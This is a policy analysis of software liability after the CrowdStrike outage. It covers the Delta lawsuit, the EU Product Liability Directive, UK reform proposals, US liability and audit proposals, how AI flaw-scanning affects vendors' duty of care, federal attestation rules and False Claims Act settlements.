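In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue much of its case against CrowdStrike, according to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The claims for gross negligence and computer trespass survived. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* (2025) links the gross negligence claim to an alleged "confidential relationship" between the companies, which could create a duty outside the contract. Transportation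 Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, which leans towards CrowdStrike, reports that the strict product liability claim failed.

Delta has not yet proved its allegations. The judge asked only whether the claims could succeed if those allegations were true, and Georgia's courts rarely dismiss a case so early. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, CrowdStrike says the contract limits damages to single-digit millions, which would be at most 2% of what Delta wants. CrowdStrike also blames Delta's slow recovery on the airline's outdated computer systems and refusal of help.

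The hospital would have a harder case than Delta. CrowdStrike's own update crashed Delta's computers, so the cause of the outage is clear and no attacker was involved. Delta can accuse CrowdStrike of trespass because the company itself changed Delta's machines, whereas in the hospital's case the gang is the trespasser. Delta can also point to a specific failure, the release of the update to everyone at once. A vendor may test a program carefully and still miss a vulnerability, as FFmpeg's maintainers did for 16 years. If Delta wins a large sum, the hospital could cite the case to challenge the licence cap and the economic loss rule, but it would still have to prove gross negligence and causation.

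So far, customers and their insurers have borne most of the cost of the outage. Seven of United Airlines' insurers paid its claim, and the airline is suing another for a $5m share (Insurance Business, *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*, 2026). An insurer that pays a claim can often sue whoever caused the loss, but it has only the customer's rights, so the same licence terms limit what it can recover.

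CrowdStrike's own costs have been small by comparison. Its *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) and a later quarterly report (CrowdStrike, 2026) show about $196m in outage-related expenses up to April 2026, after insurance. That is less than 4% of the estimated losses of Fortune 500 companies, although it excludes the concessions CrowdStrike made to keep customers. The company describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and expects its insurers to cover them entirely.

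### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union already had strict liability for defective products, and its revised Product Liability Directive now explicitly includes software. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's text covers software whether or not it is part of a physical object. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists software as a service among the products covered, so vendors can't avoid liability by supplying their programs over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. FFmpeg's volunteers would therefore owe nothing, but a company that sells a product containing FFmpeg could be liable for a defect in it.

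Under the Directive, vendors remain responsible after the sale for as long as they control the product. They can be liable for failing to provide security updates, as Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*. They also cannot use a licence to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person.

However, the Directive gives the right to compensation to "any natural person" who suffers damage, according to the European Parliament's summary, so companies and hospitals can't claim. The damage must be death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Property and data used only for professional purposes don't count, and neither does lost revenue on its own. The Directive is meant to protect consumers and other individuals, and like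 the economic loss rule, it leaves businesses to rely on contracts and insurance.

Claimants get considerable help with evidence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it has and, where appropriate, to present it in an understandable form, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Courts may also presume some of what a claimant would otherwise have to prove, unless the manufacturer shows otherwise:

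| What the claimant shows | What the court may presume |
|---|---|
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, even after disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

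The development risk defence protects manufacturers from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Germany, the Netherlands and several other countries plan to keep this defence, while Finland's draft law leaves it out. AI is likely to make it less useful to software vendors, because a vendor can hardly call a flaw undiscoverable if a publicly available model could have found it when the product was released.

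Many countries were behind schedule in August 2026. Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted laws to implement the Directive. Another 12 countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along, and seven had taken only initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The Directive doesn't apply directly, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline will have to rely on its older law.

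The new rules also apply only to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so much of the software now in use will stay under the old ones. Member states generally can't adopt stricter or looser rules than the Directive's, but some differences remain. Finland and Sweden, for example, have drafted easier tests for the presumption that helps claimants who face excessive difficulty proving their claims, and courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

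### The hospital and the patient under the EU rules

If the same attack happened in an EU country that had adopted the Directive, through software first sold in 2027, the hospital could not claim any of its $20m under the Directive, because it is not a natural person. It could still sue for breach of contract or under national negligence law, both of which the Directive leaves in place. The licence would again limit what it could recover, although some countries restrict such terms more than US states do.

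The patient would have a much better claim than in the United States. The patient could sue without having a contract with the vendor or proving that it was careless. The patient would argue that the vulnerability made the program less safe than people are entitled to expect, perhaps because the vendor had failed to issue a security update. A breach of mandatory safety rules, such as those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, would strengthen the argument. Neither the gang's attack nor the hospital's failure to install a patch would reduce the vendor's liability.

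Causation would probably be the hardest part to prove. The patient must link the flaw to the attack, the attack to the postponed operation, and the delay to the injury. A court might readily presume that link if the flaw was in a device that delivers drugs. A delayed operation is less clearly a typical result of a defect in a file-transfer program, so the patient might have to rely on the presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult. National law would decide whether compensation included pain and suffering. A patient whose records were stolen but who suffered no recognised injury could not claim under the Directive and would have to use data protection law.

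If the patient won $1m, the vendor would bear about 5% of the combined $21m loss, the same share as in the earlier model in which the vendor spent nothing on security. The Directive gives stronger incentives to makers of medical devices and cars, whose flaws can injure people directly, than to makers of office software, whose flaws mostly cost businesses money.

### Proposals for England and Wales

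The Directive does not bind Great Britain, though CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must implement it. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which recommends legal reforms, is consulting until 14 January 2027 on changes to the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but it defines a product as goods or electricity. The Commission proposes to extend the definition to AI systems and anything else, digital or not, that performs a specific function for users, according to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026). Open-source software would count if supplied commercially.

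The current Act covers death, injury and some property damage but not purely financial loss, so the hospital could not use it to recover lost revenue. The proposals would add some psychiatric harm and possibly damage to data. Courts deciding whether a product was defective would consider cybersecurity standards and whether the producer could have reduced a risk with an update after the sale.

A product could also be defective if its producer could reasonably have removed or materially reduced a risk before supplying the product, given the cost and feasibility, without losing its benefits. Under this test, vendors would have to fix more flaws as AI made them cheaper to find and repair.

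## Designing a liability law for insecure software

Congress could remove most of the obstacles the hospital would face in a US court by passing a statute that overrides licence terms, suspends the economic loss rule for software and defines how much care a vendor must take. An expert commission recommended a liability law in 2020 and the White House promised one in 2023, but Congress has not passed one. Supporters agree that vendors should pay for more of the harm but disagree about almost every detail, and the industry opposes most versions.

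### What became of the 2020 and 2023 plans

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of lawmakers and outside experts, to rethink how the United States defends itself against cyberattacks. In March 2020 the Commission made 82 recommendations, and that July its staff published 54 draft proposals for laws in *Legislative Proposals* (2020).

*Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) describes one draft, which made the companies that put a finished software product on the market ("final goods assemblers") liable for attacks through vulnerabilities they knew about and had not patched. A company met its duty by releasing a patch within 90 days of learning of the vulnerability. If it missed the deadline, victims could recover for physical harm, property damage and economic losses above $75,000, up to 15% of the company's annual revenue.

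Members of Congress proposed several of the Commission's ideas as amendments to that year's defence bill, but not software liability, according to Nextgov's *The Liability Plan to Hold Software Producers Accountable for Cybersecurity* (2020). By late 2024 the government had adopted about 80% of the recommendations, and The Record described liability as the glaring exception. The Commission's successor body, CSC 2.0 (2024), still listed it among ten priorities. Most of the law's substance was also still undecided after four years. CSC 2.0 acknowledged, in a passage quoted in Wiley Connect's *After the Cyberspace Solarium Commission’s Successful Run, What’s Left to Do?*, that a law would first have to define manufacturers' responsibilities, the conditions for liability and the penalties.

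The Biden administration took up the idea in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. It promised to work for a law that would shift liability to companies that "fail to take reasonable precautions to secure their software", with a safe harbour for those that followed good practices. Pell and Dempsey (2024) point out in *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* that no earlier White House cybersecurity strategy had gone so far.

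The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, then consulted legal experts and software companies. Many of the lawyers wanted victims to be able to sue, while officials leaned towards having a regulator set the standard of care. The office was still gathering views when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. A month later, Dempsey (2025) wrote in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* that one would normally assume the pledge was dead. By November 2025, Musser saw no particular interest from the new administration and thought only another major attack on the government was likely to test its position.

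The change of president explains only part of the delay. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* surveys 123 articles and other writings on the subject from 1967 to 2023. Of the 86 that discussed both product liability and negligence, only seven endorsed both, and neither approach became dominant over time. The writings also differed on what the law should achieve. Compensating victims was a goal in 56 and improving vendors' incentives in 41, including 25 that supported both. The sample isn't representative, but the two goals do lead to different laws. If the goal is to compensate victims, there is little reason to excuse careful vendors, whereas a law meant to improve behaviour has to specify what vendors must do and reward them for doing it.

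### Who would be liable

Most proposals follow the Solarium Commission and put liability on the final goods assembler. The Atlantic Council's *Buying down risk* (2022) compares this company to a carmaker, which is responsible for the whole car even though other firms make many of the parts. A parts maker is liable only if the part itself is defective. Since most products contain code from many sources, this rule would give large vendors a reason to check and repair the free code they use.

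Small vendors might suffer most from such a law. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, audits and insurance over many customers, but a start-up can't, so liability could strengthen the dominant firms. Lawmakers could exempt small companies or ask less of them, but attacks through their software can still do great damage. In 2017 Russian-backed hackers hid malicious code, later called NotPetya, in accounting software from Linkos Group, a small Ukrainian company. The attack spread around the world and caused about $10 billion in losses. DFRLab mentions a compromise that would exempt small vendors unless they sell to critical operators such as power stations. A cap on liability based on revenue would also help small vendors, though it wouldn't reduce their legal fees.

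### Which flaws would count

The Solarium draft covered only flaws that the vendor knew about. This gave vendors a clear task but didn't require them to write safer code. A victim attacked on day 89 would get nothing, however careless the vendor had been. Dempsey told The Record that vendors should also be liable for unknown flaws that reasonable coding practices would have avoided.

Most proposals also impose liability only if an attacker exploited the flaw. Musser objects, comparing NotPetya with the CrowdStrike outage, which also caused losses of about $10 billion. Linkos could probably have done little to stop a state-backed group, while CrowdStrike sent an inadequately tested update to everyone at once. Yet nearly all the proposals would expose Linkos to liability and spare CrowdStrike, because no attacker was involved in the outage.

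A law that covers only exploited vulnerabilities could also encourage vendors to release bad patches. Intel once fixed a vulnerability in its processors with a patch that slowed some of them by up to 50%. Under the Solarium draft, a vendor close to the 90-day deadline would have a strong incentive to release such a patch, because it would be liable for an attack but not for damage the patch caused. AI makes this worse, since a vendor that used a model to find hundreds of flaws in one week would later have hundreds of patches due in a single week.

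The industry's more basic objection is that it is unfair to punish a company for someone else's crime. Makers of food and cars are rarely sued over crimes committed by others, and US courts have often sided with manufacturers that were. Courts refused to hold Johnson & Johnson liable when someone poisoned Tylenol capsules, or a fertiliser company when terrorists made a bomb from its product.

Landlords have had less success with this argument. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), the court held a landlord liable for an assault on a tenant because it had stopped employing a doorman despite knowing about a series of assaults in the building's common areas. Only the landlord could secure the hallways, just as usually only the vendor can repair its code. But the landlord's duty depended on what it knew about the danger. By the same reasoning, vendors should be liable for attacks that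 they could foresee and cheaply prevent, but not for everything a foreign intelligence service might do. Musser concludes that if a law covers only attacks, courts should judge the vendor's conduct in light of the threat it faced rather than apply a fixed list of rules.

### Dempsey's floor, middle and safe harbour

The Atlantic Council prefers negligence to strict liability because all software has flaws and vendors should pay only for risks they could have known about. But if a law only demands "reasonable care", vendors won't know what it requires until courts have decided many cases. Car safety rules took decades to develop this way, according to Pell and Dempsey. Juries also usually decide whether a product was unreasonably dangerous and how much the maker owes without giving reasons, so other companies learn little from the verdict.

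Dempsey, in *Standards for Software Liability*, proposes a law with three parts:

| Part | Flaws it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Common mistakes that vendors know how to avoid, such as default passwords | The vendor is liable almost automatically |
| Middle | Other design flaws | The vendor is liable if it rejected a reasonable alternative design that cost little more, and the product was unreasonably unsafe as a result |
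| Safe harbour | Hard-to-detect flaws that remain even though the vendor followed specified development practices | The vendor is not liable |

Dempsey's floor resembles a building code. US rules require a lawnmower's blade to stop within three seconds, which anyone can check with a stopwatch. Government guidance on secure development instead calls for vendors to identify their own risks and respond to them, so a vendor that underestimates the risks can justify weak protection. The floor would therefore consist of rules about the product. It might contain two dozen to a hundred items, drawn from a public list of common software weaknesses kept by MITRE, a non-profit that works for the government. One example is SQL injection, in which an attacker types commands into a form and the program passes them to its database.

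Suppose the gang in the hospital example got in through SQL injection, as the criminals who attacked MOVEit did in 2023. The floor would make the vendor liable, however good its procedures were. If the gang used a subtle flaw that good procedures had missed, the safe harbour would protect the vendor and the hospital would bear the loss. For the law to work, Congress would also have to override licence disclaimers and the economic loss rule.

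Some security practitioners doubt that a fixed list can work. A practice that is dangerous in a bank's software may be harmless in a program that nobody has reason to attack. Dempsey's list also includes types of flaw, such as buffer overflows, that can be obvious or stay hidden for years. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold. Biczók and colleagues explain that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has suggested scoring the remedy for each type of flaw by cost, familiarity and technical feasibility, and calling a flaw "unforgivable" if the remedy is easy.

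The trade group BSA warns that liability would distract vendors from more valuable work, and the warning has some merit. Skilled engineers are scarce, and a vendor that expects lawsuits will have some of them write records for lawyers instead of fixing code. The vendor may also become less open. CrowdStrike published a detailed account of its mistakes after the outage, which a company facing unlimited claims might not have done. Industry representatives add that liability would also distract the government from more useful work, such as encouraging boards of directors to oversee security. The objection is much weaker for the floor, because removing SQL injection flaws is security work and vendors need little legal advice to follow a clear rule, but it still applies to the middle part, where experts would argue in court over what counts as a reasonable alternative.

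In SC Media's *Software liability*, Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, supports secure software but fears that people would exploit a new liability law for money. Attacks are so common, and their causes often so unclear, that a vague law would expose both careful and careless vendors to lawsuits. Vendors might settle even weak claims because fighting them costs more. The Atlantic Council, which supports liability, concedes that private lawsuits could overburden vendors with legal fees.

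Pugh offers state safe-harbour laws as a model. Ohio, Utah and Connecticut protect companies from some claims over data breaches if their security programmes reasonably conform to industry standards. These laws mainly concern organisations that hold data, and these organisations already face lawsuits when they lose it. Software vendors face very few, so a safe harbour would give them little reason to change unless Congress also created a liability that it could protect them from.

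Vendors also warn that liability would slow innovation. A start-up with an unusual product can't predict how a jury would judge it and may decide not to sell it, and nobody would know what had been lost. Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham School of Law replied in The Record that lawsuits have not driven carmakers out of business. Dempsey argues that the current rules hold back innovation in security. Of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses on MITRE's 2024 list, 21 had also been on the previous year's list. Meanwhile, Google had added 1.5 million lines of Rust, a newer programming language, to Android without any memory-safety flaws, which account for many serious vulnerabilities. This shows that a large company could use safer methods, but it doesn't show how much they would cost a small one.

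### Lawsuits, regulators and ruinous judgments

Dempsey would leave enforcement mainly to lawsuits between businesses, because business customers bear most of the losses and no federal agency clearly has the expertise and staff for the job. A regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission, however, could act before anyone was harmed. It would also be a single enforcer, whereas private enforcement could lead to thousands of lawsuits over one flaw in a popular product.

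Those lawsuits could bankrupt a vendor, for the same reasons courts might follow *Strauss*. Musser calls the risks correlated (all customers run the same code), cascading (losses spread to strangers) and concentrated (a few vendors dominate the market).

The Solarium draft's cap of 15% of annual revenue was meant to prevent ruinous judgments, but the draft did not make clear whether the cap applied to each plaintiff or to all of them together. Musser considers a vendor whose customers include 425 of the 500 largest US companies. If each of them could recover 15% of the vendor's revenue, the vendor could owe up to 6,375% of its revenue, or $63.75 billion for a vendor with revenue of $1 billion.

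With a single cap, the same vendor would never owe more than $150m. But if each of the 425 customers had lost $10m, the first 15 to win final judgments would take the full $150m and the other 410 would get nothing. So every customer would rush to court, perhaps before anyone understood what had happened. European laws avoid this problem because their caps apply to fines, which only a few regulators can impose.

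An ordinary class action decides many victims' claims in one case, but victims can leave it and sue separately, and those with the largest losses would do so to avoid the cap. Musser suggests a less common type that nobody can leave, which US courts use when a limited fund must satisfy many claims. A vendor could convert any lawsuit over a software flaw into such a class action. The fund would be a set percentage of the vendor's annual profits, and the court would divide it among everyone with a claim, from large companies to victims of identity theft.

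If the fund in this example were also $150m, each customer would recover about $350,000 of its $10m loss. That is poor compensation, but the threat of losing $150m could still change the vendor's behaviour. With the values of p₀ and k from the earlier model and no other losses, the vendor would spend about $5.4m on security, which would reduce the chance of attack from 20% to 1.3%. The social optimum would be about $12m. A capped law can therefore greatly improve incentives while doing little for victims, so people with different goals will disagree about whether it works.

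Musser would also limit who can sue. He thinks software vendors should be treated like professionals, who usually owe compensation for financial losses caused by careless work only to clients and a few others close to the contract. The hospital could sue its vendor, but patients whose records had leaked could not. Musser argues that the hospital's claim would deter carelessness well enough, because a company that suffers a breach typically loses far more than any single person whose data it held. This limit would prevent losses from leading to claims by strangers, but a vendor with thousands of customers could still face bankruptcy, so Musser accepts that a law might need other limits.

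### Open-source authors

Almost every proposal would exempt people who publish code for anyone to use without charge. Only nine of the writings in DFRLab's survey discussed these developers, and none supported making them liable. Many of these developers are volunteers, who might stop publishing if they could be sued. A project may also have hundreds of contributors, with no obvious way to divide the blame.

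Under most schemes, a company that builds open-source code into a product it sells would be responsible for that code. Biczók and colleagues argue that this would not make vendors stop using open-source code, as some people fear. A vendor would be just as liable for code it wrote itself, so it would gain nothing by avoiding free code of the same quality. Liability would also give the vendor a reason to check open-source code and send fixes back to its developers.

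### The CrowdStrike outage under a system of audits

Biczók and colleagues propose combining liability with audits. A product audit would check software against a minimum standard, and a process audit would check how the vendor develops, tests and releases it. They ask what would have happened if this system had existed before the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.

They assume that CrowdStrike's testing was weak because the company chose to release features quickly and keep costs low, not because it lacked skill. They also assume that the law would ban the sale of products that failed the minimum audit. The process audit would be voluntary, but a vendor that passed it would have its liability waived or capped, and one that skipped or failed it would be fully liable.

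CrowdStrike would have had to pass the product audit before it could sell its software. It would also have had a strong financial reason to pass the process audit, and so to test more thoroughly and release updates to a few machines first. Microsoft could have demanded the same minimum standard from any program running in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. Biczók and colleagues conclude that an audit before the outage would probably have left CrowdStrike, its customers and their passengers better off than the investigation that followed. They do not estimate how much money the audit would have saved.

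The argument is most convincing for staged releases, because an auditor can easily check whether a company uses them, and they would have limited the damage whatever the fault. An audit might not have found the fault itself, which CrowdStrike's own tests had missed several times. The fault also reached customers in a routine update, and no auditor could review every update to a security product. Biczók and colleagues recognise that an audit happens once while software changes constantly.

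Even if CrowdStrike had passed an audit and the outage had still happened, the waiver would have left customers with most of their losses. Insurance could not have covered those losses either. The policies that Biczók and colleagues cite for technology companies pay at most $10m, about 0.2% of the estimated $5.4 billion that Fortune 500 companies lost.

### When a vendor could have scanned its code

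All these proposals predate Claude Mythos Preview. Musser observed in 2025 that most flaws are easy to patch once found, so the main question in a negligence case is how much the vendor should have spent looking for them. AI has made flaws much easier to find, so most of the work now lies in repairing them. Courts will therefore have to ask whether a vendor repaired its flaws in a sensible order, as well as whether it searched hard enough.

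The main proposals would treat a vendor that did not scan its code very differently. Applied to a flaw that attackers later exploit, they would work roughly as follows:

| Proposal | The vendor never scanned its code | The vendor found the flaw and left it |
|---|---|---|
| Solarium draft | Not liable unless it learned of the flaw in some other way | Liable after 90 days |
| Dempsey | Liable if the flaw is on the forbidden list; otherwise it depends on the design and on whether the safe harbour requires scanning | Probably liable, since good practice includes repairing known flaws |
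| Musser | Liable to its customers if a competent developer would have scanned | Liable to its customers if a competent developer would have repaired the flaw by then |
| Biczók and colleagues | Possible penalty if common tools would easily have found the flaw | Possible penalty for releasing software with a known flaw |

The duty in the Solarium draft covers only known flaws, and any duty limited in this way rewards vendors for not looking for more. This mattered less in 2020, because searching was expensive and outsiders were likely to find only a few of the flaws.

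Under a negligence standard, a vendor that could have scanned its code and didn't would often be negligent. Suppose a scan costs $20,000, checking and repairing what it finds costs another $500,000, and a serious attack would cause $100m of harm. Under Learned Hand's test, the vendor should do the work if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 0.52 percentage points. That condition is easy to meet for widely used hospital software, but the possible harm from a small program that handles nothing sensitive might be too low to justify the cost.

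A vendor might answer that most of its competitors did not scan either. Hand rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where tugboats without working radios had missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few other tug owners supplied radios, but Hand held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Musser's malpractice standard would make it harder for plaintiffs to win with Hand's argument, because courts would presume that normal professional practice was reasonable and juries could depart from it only in exceptional cases.

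A court should judge a vendor by the tools available to the vendor at the time, so a company without access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 was not careless for failing to use it. But each new public model can find flaws in products that customers already have. If the duty of care continues after the sale, vendors would have to scan supported products again as models improved.

To show that a scan would have found the flaw, the victim's expert could take a model that was available when the software was released, run it repeatedly on the original code without telling it where to look, and count how often it reported the flaw. Nine successes in ten runs would be strong evidence, while one in a thousand would be weak evidence.

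A safe harbour could undo this incentive if its list of required practices became outdated. A vendor that met a standard written before 2026 might be protected even though it had never run an AI scan. Lawmakers can draw little from the older literature. Only one of the 123 writings DFRLab surveyed explicitly discussed security audits or simulated attacks on the code as part of a liability law. Biczók and colleagues propose giving each audit standard a version number and updating it regularly. If protection under an old version also expired, vendors would have to adopt better scanning tools to stay protected.

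## Federal purchasing rules and the politics of mandatory standards in the United States

The US government is a major buyer of software and can refuse products that don't meet its conditions. The president can therefore set security standards for many vendors without waiting for Congress to pass a law. The Biden administration began to do this in 2021. The Trump administration withdrew the main requirement in January 2026, less than three months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

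### Setting standards as a buyer

The legal basis for federal software purchasing rules is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which makes each agency responsible for protecting its information and systems, including systems that contractors run for it. This and other laws let the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, set security standards for agencies. Agencies may use only software that meets these standards, so vendors that don't comply lose the sale, although the law doesn't require them to comply.

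Federal purchasing rules, like a large bank's demands, can also benefit a vendor's other customers. But they give a hospital no right to compensation, and a vendor with no federal customers can ignore the standard.

How long a standard lasts depends partly on its legal form. A new president can revoke an executive order, and a new budget director can rescind a memo, with a signature. A clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal contracts, would bind vendors directly and be harder to undo, because officials normally have to publish a proposal and invite comments before changing it. The Biden administration planned such a clause but left office without adopting it.

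### From the SolarWinds attack to a signed form

In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and the update went to thousands of organisations, including federal agencies. Crowell's *Software De-Simplified* traces the later attestation form to this attack and smaller ones like it. President Biden issued Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity*, in May 2021.

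The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, to identify good development practices. The budget office then had to make agencies follow them when buying software. Officials were also to draft a FAR clause requiring vendors to follow the practices and attest, in a signed statement, that they do. Once the clause was final, agencies would remove noncompliant products from their main purchasing contracts.

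NIST's Secure Software Development Framework groups its practices under four headings: preparing the organisation, protecting code from tampering, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. It largely lets vendors decide how to carry them out, based on the risks they see.

In September 2022, the budget office made this guidance a requirement in memo M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022). Agencies had to get an attestation from the vendor before using new software or a major new version of existing software. The vendor could submit an independent assessment instead. If it couldn't attest to a practice, it could explain how it was reducing the risk and submit a plan for closing the gap. The budget director could grant waivers in exceptional circumstances.

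The first deadline, for critical software, was originally 11 June 2023. Two days before it, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18, Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2023) postponed it until three months after the government approved a standard form. The memo, M-23-16, also exempted free products such as web browsers, because their users have no chance to negotiate with the vendor. Agencies didn't need attestations from component makers either, because the vendor of the finished product was best placed to make sure the components were safe. But an agency had to stop using a product if the vendor offered neither an attestation nor a satisfactory plan.

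CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* gives 11 March 2024 as the form's release date, almost three years after the order. Less than two years later, the requirement was gone:

| Date | Document | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Executive Order 14028 | Ordered guidance from NIST, compliance by agencies and a future contract clause |
| September 2022 | M-22-18 | Required attestations before agencies used new software |
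| June 2023 | M-23-16 | Postponed the deadlines and narrowed the scope |
| January 2025 | Executive Order 14144 | Ordered vendors to supply evidence and CISA to check it |
| June 2025 | Executive Order 14306 | Removed the checks but kept the work on NIST's framework |
| January 2026 | M-26-05 | Rescinded both memos and left each agency to decide what to require |

### What an attestation proves

The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signs the form. According to CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), the signer states that "to the best of my knowledge" the company consistently does four things:

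- It develops software in secure environments, with measures such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password).
- It makes a "good-faith effort" to keep its sources of code trustworthy.
- It records where its code came from, as far as feasible.
- It uses automated tools or similar methods to check for vulnerabilities, and accepts reports of them from outsiders.

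A deliberately false statement in the attestation may be a crime. The attestation also covers future versions of the product until the vendor tells the agency that its practices have changed.

An attestation is therefore evidence of how a company works, limited by what the signer knows and is willing to admit. It doesn't prove that the product is free of serious vulnerabilities, or even that the vendor has repaired the ones it knows about. The 2021 order had called for tools that check for vulnerabilities "and remediate them", but the form requires only "a policy or process to address discovered security vulnerabilities" before release. A policy of repairing only the worst flaws would arguably be enough. A vendor that found 500 flaws with an AI model and repaired 50 could sign truthfully, and so could one that ran an old scanning tool and found ten.

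Dempsey criticised the scheme because it regulated how vendors work, in the hope that better products would follow. Even the processes were loosely defined. For example, the form required vendors to encrypt sensitive data only "to the extent practicable". Dempsey wanted vendors to attest to features of the product instead, such as the absence of default passwords, SQL injection flaws and flaws from the KEV catalogue. An agency could test many of these claims itself, whereas it would have to investigate the vendor to test a claim of good faith.

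Some scholars cited by Biczók and colleagues hope that disclosure to buyers could achieve much of what liability would, at a lower cost. The federal scheme was badly designed for this purpose because it kept the most useful information private. Vendors could choose whether to publish their attestations, but neither they nor the agencies could post independent assessments or lists of gaps. A hospital comparing two products could therefore learn at most that both vendors had signed the same form. The secrecy was understandable, since a list of a vendor's weaknesses would also help attackers.

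### The plan to check attestations

NIST suggested that agencies could check whether an attestation was true through site visits, independent assessments, continuous monitoring and a review of detailed technical records. These methods cost more than collecting a form, and M-22-18 left agencies to decide when a product was critical enough to need more than the vendor's attestation.

On 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office, President Biden ordered a central system for checking software vendors' security attestations. Executive Order 14144, the White House's *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), acknowledged that some vendors promised to follow good practices but left well-known, exploitable vulnerabilities in their products. Vendors would have to send CISA machine-readable attestations, supporting evidence and a list of their civilian agency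 customers. CISA would check every attestation for completeness and continuously test a sample against the evidence. The National Cyber Director would publish the results, naming the vendors, and could refer failures to the Attorney General.

The new duties for vendors required a change to the FAR, and CISA's programme was to start only after that. Officials had not changed the FAR by June 2025, when President Trump cancelled the whole scheme with Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (White House, 2025). The order kept several technical projects, including an update of NIST's framework and new guidance on installing patches safely. It renumbers some passages before replacing them, so it isn't entirely clear which text it deletes, but on the natural reading it also removed an instruction to add NIST's updated practices to the attestation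 requirement.

The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes the order as moving cybersecurity responsibilities from the federal government to industry, or removing them altogether. However, the order kept a plan to use the government's buying power in one area, consumer connected devices. Officials were to write a rule requiring vendors to put a US security label, the Cyber Trust Mark, on the devices they sell to agencies from January 2027.

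The June order left the attestation requirement itself in place, but the budget office ended it on 23 January 2026 with memo M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). Under the memo, agencies must keep an inventory of their software and hardware and write security policies suited to their own risks. An agency may still use the attestation form, and its contracts may require a current software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product.

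M-26-05 is hard to reconcile with the 2021 order, which Executive Order 14306 did not amend. The 2021 order told the budget office to require agencies to comply with NIST's guidance, but Vought says only that agencies "can reference" NIST's framework. A vendor's customers could probably do nothing about the conflict, because executive orders usually state that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court.

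### False Claims Act settlements

A vendor that lies to the government about security can still be liable under the False Claims Act, which applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment or causes someone else to. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money. The Justice Department began a programme of cybersecurity cases in October 2021, and the Trump administration has continued it, according to Data Protection Report's *The DOJ's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative Lives On* (2026).

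The most relevant case for software vendors concerns Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA. The government alleged that between 2016 and 2023 the company sold agencies machines with vulnerable software and had no adequate programme to find and repair the flaws. It also alleged that Illumina falsely claimed to meet security standards, including NIST's. According to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the company settled in July 2025 for $9.8m, and $1.9m of that went to a former manager who had sued. The settlement made no finding of liability.

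The government did not need to show that anyone had attacked the machines because, as National Law Review explains, it considered Illumina's claims for payment false even without a breach. This avoids the causation problem that the hospital in the earlier example would face.

Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act Risk* describes several other settlements:

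| Company | Date | Amount | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raytheon and related companies | May 2025 | $8.4m | No security plan for an internal development system |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6m | Gave itself a score of 104; a consultant later found −142 |
| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | $2.04m | One network did not meet required standards |
| Aero Turbine and its owner | July 2025 | $1.75m | Did not meet security terms in an Air Force contract; reported itself |
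| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | Submitted a score of 98 for an environment that did not exist |
| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | Gave itself a perfect 110; government assessors found −170 |

The scores measure compliance with NIST's rules for protecting sensitive government information, on a scale from −203 to 110. The cases show how far a self-assessment can be from the truth when nobody checks it, but not how often contractors exaggerate, because the government chose which cases to pursue.

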